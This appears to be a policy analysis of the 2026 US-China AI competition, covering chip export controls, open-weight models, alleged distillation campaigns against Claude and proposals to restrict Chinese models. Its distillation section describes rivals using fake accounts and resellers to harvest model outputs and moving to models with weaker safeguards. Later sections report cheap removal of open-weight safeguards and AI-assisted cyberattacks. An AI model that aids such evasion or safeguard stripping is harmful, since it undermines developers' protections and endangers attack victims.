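Stopping Nvidia's sales sends customers and money to Huawei, but restricting chipmaking machinery and foreign HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make with that money. The self-reliance argument is therefore much stronger against a policy that restricts only chips than against the combination of controls the United States uses.

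The two readings of the controls are also partly about different years. China could have less computing power in 2026 because of them and more in 2035. To separate the readings, one would have to compare China's total computing power with what it would have been without controls:

net effect = extra domestic chips − foreign chips lost

Foreign chips lost here means the chips that companies would have bought freely, minus those they still manage to import, smuggle or rent.

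A rough calculation for 2026 can start with the assumption most favorable to the self-reliance argument, that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, so all 880,000 H100-equivalents count as extra. Huang has put China's AI chip market at $50 billion a year. That would buy 1.25 million chips at about $40,000 each, the price Epoch uses for Nvidia's B300. If each chip matched 2.3 H100s, as the slightly older B200 does on paper, they would provide about 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

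China would then have lost about two million H100-equivalents in one year, before counting the chips it smuggles and rents. If smuggling and rental replaced less than that, the controls reduced China's computing power in 2026 even on this generous assumption. Estimates of rental vary so widely that the loss could be small, but Chinese companies could also have rented chips if there had been no controls.

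Judging the long-run effect of the controls requires evidence about how quickly China's chip industry would have developed without them. The industry's growth since 2022 is not enough, because Beijing was already subsidising it. It would be better to compare Chinese progress in technologies that the United States restricted with progress in similar ones that it did not, such as machines for making advanced chips and machines for making older ones. If the two developed at similar rates before the controls and the restricted technology developed faster afterwards, the controls would be a likely cause.

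Beijing complicates that comparison by giving the most money to the technologies it considers strategic, which are often the ones Washington restricts. A researcher would have to compare technologies with similar subsidies, or find restrictions whose timing had little to do with Chinese policy. The sudden American ban on H20 sales in April 2025 might be one such restriction. It would be good evidence that the ban helped Huawei if Chinese companies ordered many more Huawei chips in the following weeks than they had planned. But extra orders would add to China's computing power only if Huawei could fill them, and in 2026 it does not have the memory to do so.

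Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow, but not enough to lift Huawei's output in 2028 far above 1% of Nvidia's without foreign HBM. If Huawei does much better than that with Chinese memory and Chinese machines, the argument that the controls hastened self-reliance will look considerably stronger.

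## How open and restricted models affect the AI race

A country can lead in AI by building the most capable model, by having the most users abroad, or by spreading AI fastest through its own economy. American companies build the most capable models, while Chinese companies have become the main suppliers of strong models that anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights helps with some of these aims and hurts others.

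### What openness does for each kind of lead

Releasing a model openly usually reduces a developer's lead in capability. Competitors can study and build on the published weights, and the developer gives up revenue that could have paid for chips. Chinese companies are trying several ways to earn money from open models, but it is uncertain whether these will last, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

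A developer that is behind loses less by publishing, because its rivals already have something better. This may explain part of the difference in openness between the two countries. If so, Chinese companies should become more secretive as they catch up. Alibaba's decision in November to keep the weights of its latest Qwen model private fits that prediction.

Releasing a model openly helps most with winning users abroad. A university in Nairobi can download the model for free, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own computers. The university doesn't need a contract with the developer, and no government can switch the model off.

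The effect on a country's own economy is harder to measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models let Chinese factories adopt AI without the best chips. Those factories then produce data about machines and processes, which companies can use to improve their AI. The argument is plausible, especially for robots, but it depends on companies collecting useful data and sharing it with developers.

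Open models also help companies in other countries adopt AI. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), American technology companies argue that American leadership will depend on whether AI spreads into every sector and not on a single frontier model. Many of these companies sell chips or cloud services that open models need, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

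### How capability passes between rivals

American developers can read Chinese technical reports and download the weights of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to repeat Moonshot's training run.

Researchers also carry knowledge between employers. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a valuable secret about training may be only a sentence long. An engineer can remember it and take it to a new employer without export officers noticing.

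Thieves have also used other methods. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Three months later, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Stealing a model's weights would be more serious than any of these thefts, because the thief could run the model immediately.

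Distillation gives a rival less than the weights would, but it requires only access to the model's answers. The rival sends many prompts to the stronger "teacher" model, removes the bad answers and trains a "student" model to give answers similar to the remaining ones. The rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

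Toner explains that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training a student model, but does not copy the whole teacher model. The student's developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from.

### The distillation dispute

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month.

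In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
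| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These totals are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and the companies used Claude for different things. Z.AI, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training.

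Suppose that each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful text. The total would be

(1.51 × 10^8) × 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10^11 tokens,

which is less than 1% of the 40 trillion tokens that a developer might use to train a large model. Distillation therefore supplies a small part of the text. That part may be unusually valuable, though, because developers use carefully chosen examples late in training to teach a model how to reason, write code and use tools.

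Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In April, Toner had told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. Chan points to genuine innovations in their published research.

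The agencies may have seen classified evidence, and Anthropic's larger numbers came out after Toner testified. But the number of exchanges measures a company's effort rather than its model's improvement. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would be a better test. Anthropic reports large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which suggests that distillation has a substantial effect but doesn't show that it is the main factor.

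The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker. In July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build it. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the June 2026 directive took it offline until 1 July, and according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, an older family of models. Moonshot could have used Fable late in Kimi K3's training, but there is little public evidence that it did.

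MOFCOM replied that distillation is a neutral and common technique, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also reports MOFCOM's complaint that American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on users. In at least one apparent case of distillation by an American company, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

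The example supports MOFCOM's claim that the technique is common, but it doesn't answer the accusation of fraud. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false identities or stolen credit cards. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that many writers and publishers accuse the American companies of training on their work without permission. These accusations make the companies less sympathetic victims, but they don't excuse the fake accounts.

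### Why Washington has mostly issued warnings

On 23 April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department then told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Yet by 20 November the US government had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

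The US government's usual tools are poorly suited to stopping unauthorised distillation. Current export controls do not cover it, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Sanctions could hurt the Chinese companies accused of it, but China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has promised "resolute countermeasures", according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026), and the US administration has been trying to preserve a trade truce.

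Developers have therefore had to do most of the work themselves. Anthropic now checks the identity of some suspicious users and hides more of Claude's reasoning. Such measures can shift copying to less protected models. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because those had weaker safeguards.

The joint advisory also suggested that companies quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. This could spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly pay for bad answers. Toner warns that strict defences can make American products less attractive to legitimate customers.

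### How widely people use Chinese open models

The most quoted figure on the use of Chinese open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The 61% figure covers only the leading models on one platform, not all AI use.

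OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy access directly from Anthropic, and its customers probably care more about price than most. But the data also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report's warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

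Counting tokens also says little about money. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models handled 61 of every 100 tokens and the other 39 all cost 30 times as much, the Chinese share of spending would be

61 ÷ (61 + 39 × 30) ≈ 5%.

With a fivefold price difference, it would be about 24%. Chinese companies can therefore be well ahead in usage on this platform but far behind in revenue.

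| Measure | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2026 | Chinese open models had about 61% of usage among the top models | One platform, top models only |
| OpenRouter, August 2026 | 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Includes some non-Chinese models |
| OpenRouter, October 2026 | The three most used models were Chinese | Rankings change quickly |
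| Hugging Face, late 2025 | Seven of the ten most downloaded models came from Chinese laboratories | A download does not show that anyone uses the model |

American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models that developers built from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That is more than they built from Meta's and Google's models combined. Many of these may be small experiments, but the downloads, the adapted models and the OpenRouter data all suggest that Chinese companies lead in open models.

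DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families for use in its operations. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, through American providers, and relies overwhelmingly on American ones. Thomson Reuters uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own systems. A company can therefore count as a user of Chinese AI even if it spends most of its AI budget on American products.

### Did the June directive drive users away?

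The day after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. The company advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

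Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the directive, writing that "None of this was coincidence." This is convincing for Sakana's slogan, which refers directly to the problem. But the directive cannot have prompted the models themselves, because no company trains a large model in a day. Z.AI may have brought its release forward or rewritten the announcement, but it must have been working on GLM-5.2 for months. Rio's model was probably also well under way. The directive mainly helped these developers promote their models.

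Governments had also been moving towards models they could run themselves. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, built on Qwen, came out in September 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme adopted Qwen that November. Cost, local languages and control over data were good enough reasons to do so before Fable was known. The 61% figure was published on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the directive, so nearly all of that growth must have had other causes.

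The directive could still have affected customers' later decisions. A foreign hospital now knows that an American official can cut off a model overnight, and even a rare cutoff can matter to a customer that needs the service every day. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

Researchers could test whether the directive damaged trust in American AI by comparing how quickly foreign and American customers moved to open models before and after June. Anthropic cut off both groups, but foreign customers had much more reason to fear a repeat. If they moved faster than Americans did, the directive would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to account for Kimi K3, which came out in July and gave everyone another reason to switch. No one appears to have made this comparison, so the damage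 is plausible but unmeasured.

### Does China's draft threaten the supply?

China's October 2026 draft catalogue, which would require licences to export the largest models, raised a similar fear about Chinese suppliers. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting open models continue to flow out while making clear that it can stop them. Shivam notes that controls on a few advanced models could leave most of the open-weight market unaffected.

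If MOFCOM keeps its promise of automatic licences for open-source releases, little should change at first. But a company that plans to use the next version of Qwen would depend on a licensing system that Beijing could tighten later.

This power takes effect more slowly than the one Washington used in June. If Beijing stopped all new releases, Airbnb could keep running the version of Qwen it has. The model would gradually fall behind newer ones, and Airbnb would have months to choose a replacement. Customers that use a Chinese model only over the internet have less protection, because the developer can close their accounts.

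It is too early to tell whether the draft has changed what foreign users do. Some efforts to build alternatives began before it, such as the coalition of developers Nvidia started in March 2026 to make open models. Alibaba's unexplained decision to withhold its latest weights may worry customers more than the draft does, because it shows that the supply of open models can shrink even without a government order.

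### The security case against open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so it matters how easily users can remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of removing them from Z.AI's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report cites an American developer's finding that this model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

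If that comparison is right, keeping Mythos Preview private gave defenders about five months. That could be enough time to fix many serious flaws, but only if the companies responsible for the vulnerable software use it.

The committees also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not that the banks would have been safe without them. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies and a group of extortionists using Claude, a closed model, in attacks on many organisations. One attacker worked for about three weeks with a stolen AI access key. But Anthropic could at least ban the attackers, whereas DeepSeek could not have banned someone running its weights on a private computer.

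Supporters of openness say that defenders need these models too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. A bank can inspect an open model, run it without sending data to anyone, and adapt it to search for flaws in its own software. This helps defenders, but an attacker needs only one important system that they failed to repair. The case for withholding weights is therefore much stronger for the few models with exceptional hacking or weapons skills than for ordinary ones.

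The committees also warn that Chinese models may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this vague, since the same is true of any AI system, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. Customers can also avoid some risks by running the weights themselves. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, but those customers were using the companies' online services. A customer running its own copy of the model would not have sent its data to either company.

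### Influence and dependence

Some American lawmakers fear that cheap Chinese models will follow the path of Huawei's network equipment, which became so common in rural America that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

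The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can often replace a model by changing some software and testing the result, though the committees say this can take months for a heavily adapted model. The OpenRouter figures are also evidence against strong dependence. If Chinese models went from under 2% to a majority in about two years, customers there can evidently switch quickly and could switch back.

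Influence over developers may last longer, because engineers who learn to adapt Qwen will write tools and guides for it, which will make it the easier choice for the next project. The United States would lose some of that influence by restricting its own models abroad, as it did in June, and could lose more if American companies publish few good alternatives to Qwen.

### American proposals to limit Chinese models

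The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models in 2025, but officials who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. After Kimi K3 appeared, the administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta resisted. The administration backed off in August.

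Both sides had money at stake. Chinese models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, while Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. Nearly 200 American start-ups also asked Washington not to cut off access, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*. They have a financial interest too, but as customers, whose costs would rise first if access were cut off.

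The Entity List would be a poor way to stop Americans from using these models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* suggests that a listing would require American companies to get licences to use the developers' technology, but the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company rather than what they download from it. Z.AI is already on the list and still releases models that Americans can use. A listing might deter customers, but the government would need a different rule to stop them from using the models.

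The current proposals are narrower. On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Reuters reported the same day that the administration was considering requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

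A ban in sensitive federal systems is easy to defend, because the government can afford alternatives and a hidden flaw there could be very damaging. Neither that ban nor a general one would stop a criminal in another country from using the same model. A general ban would also make AI more expensive for American businesses, which could slow its spread through the economy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) opposes both a ban and inaction, and wants the government to gather better evidence about the risks.

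Disclosure would be less burdensome, but customers learn very little from a notice that a company uses Qwen unless it also states who runs the model and what data the model receives. Airbnb's use of Qwen through American providers is quite different from sending customers' messages to a server in China. A rule that treated the two alike could discourage companies from using American providers, which is the safer arrangement.

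Uren prefers the House report's proposal to build a competitive American open model. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI already publish open models, and a better one could win back users without a ban. Chinese developers could also download it for free, so the United States would give up some of its lead in capability to gain users.
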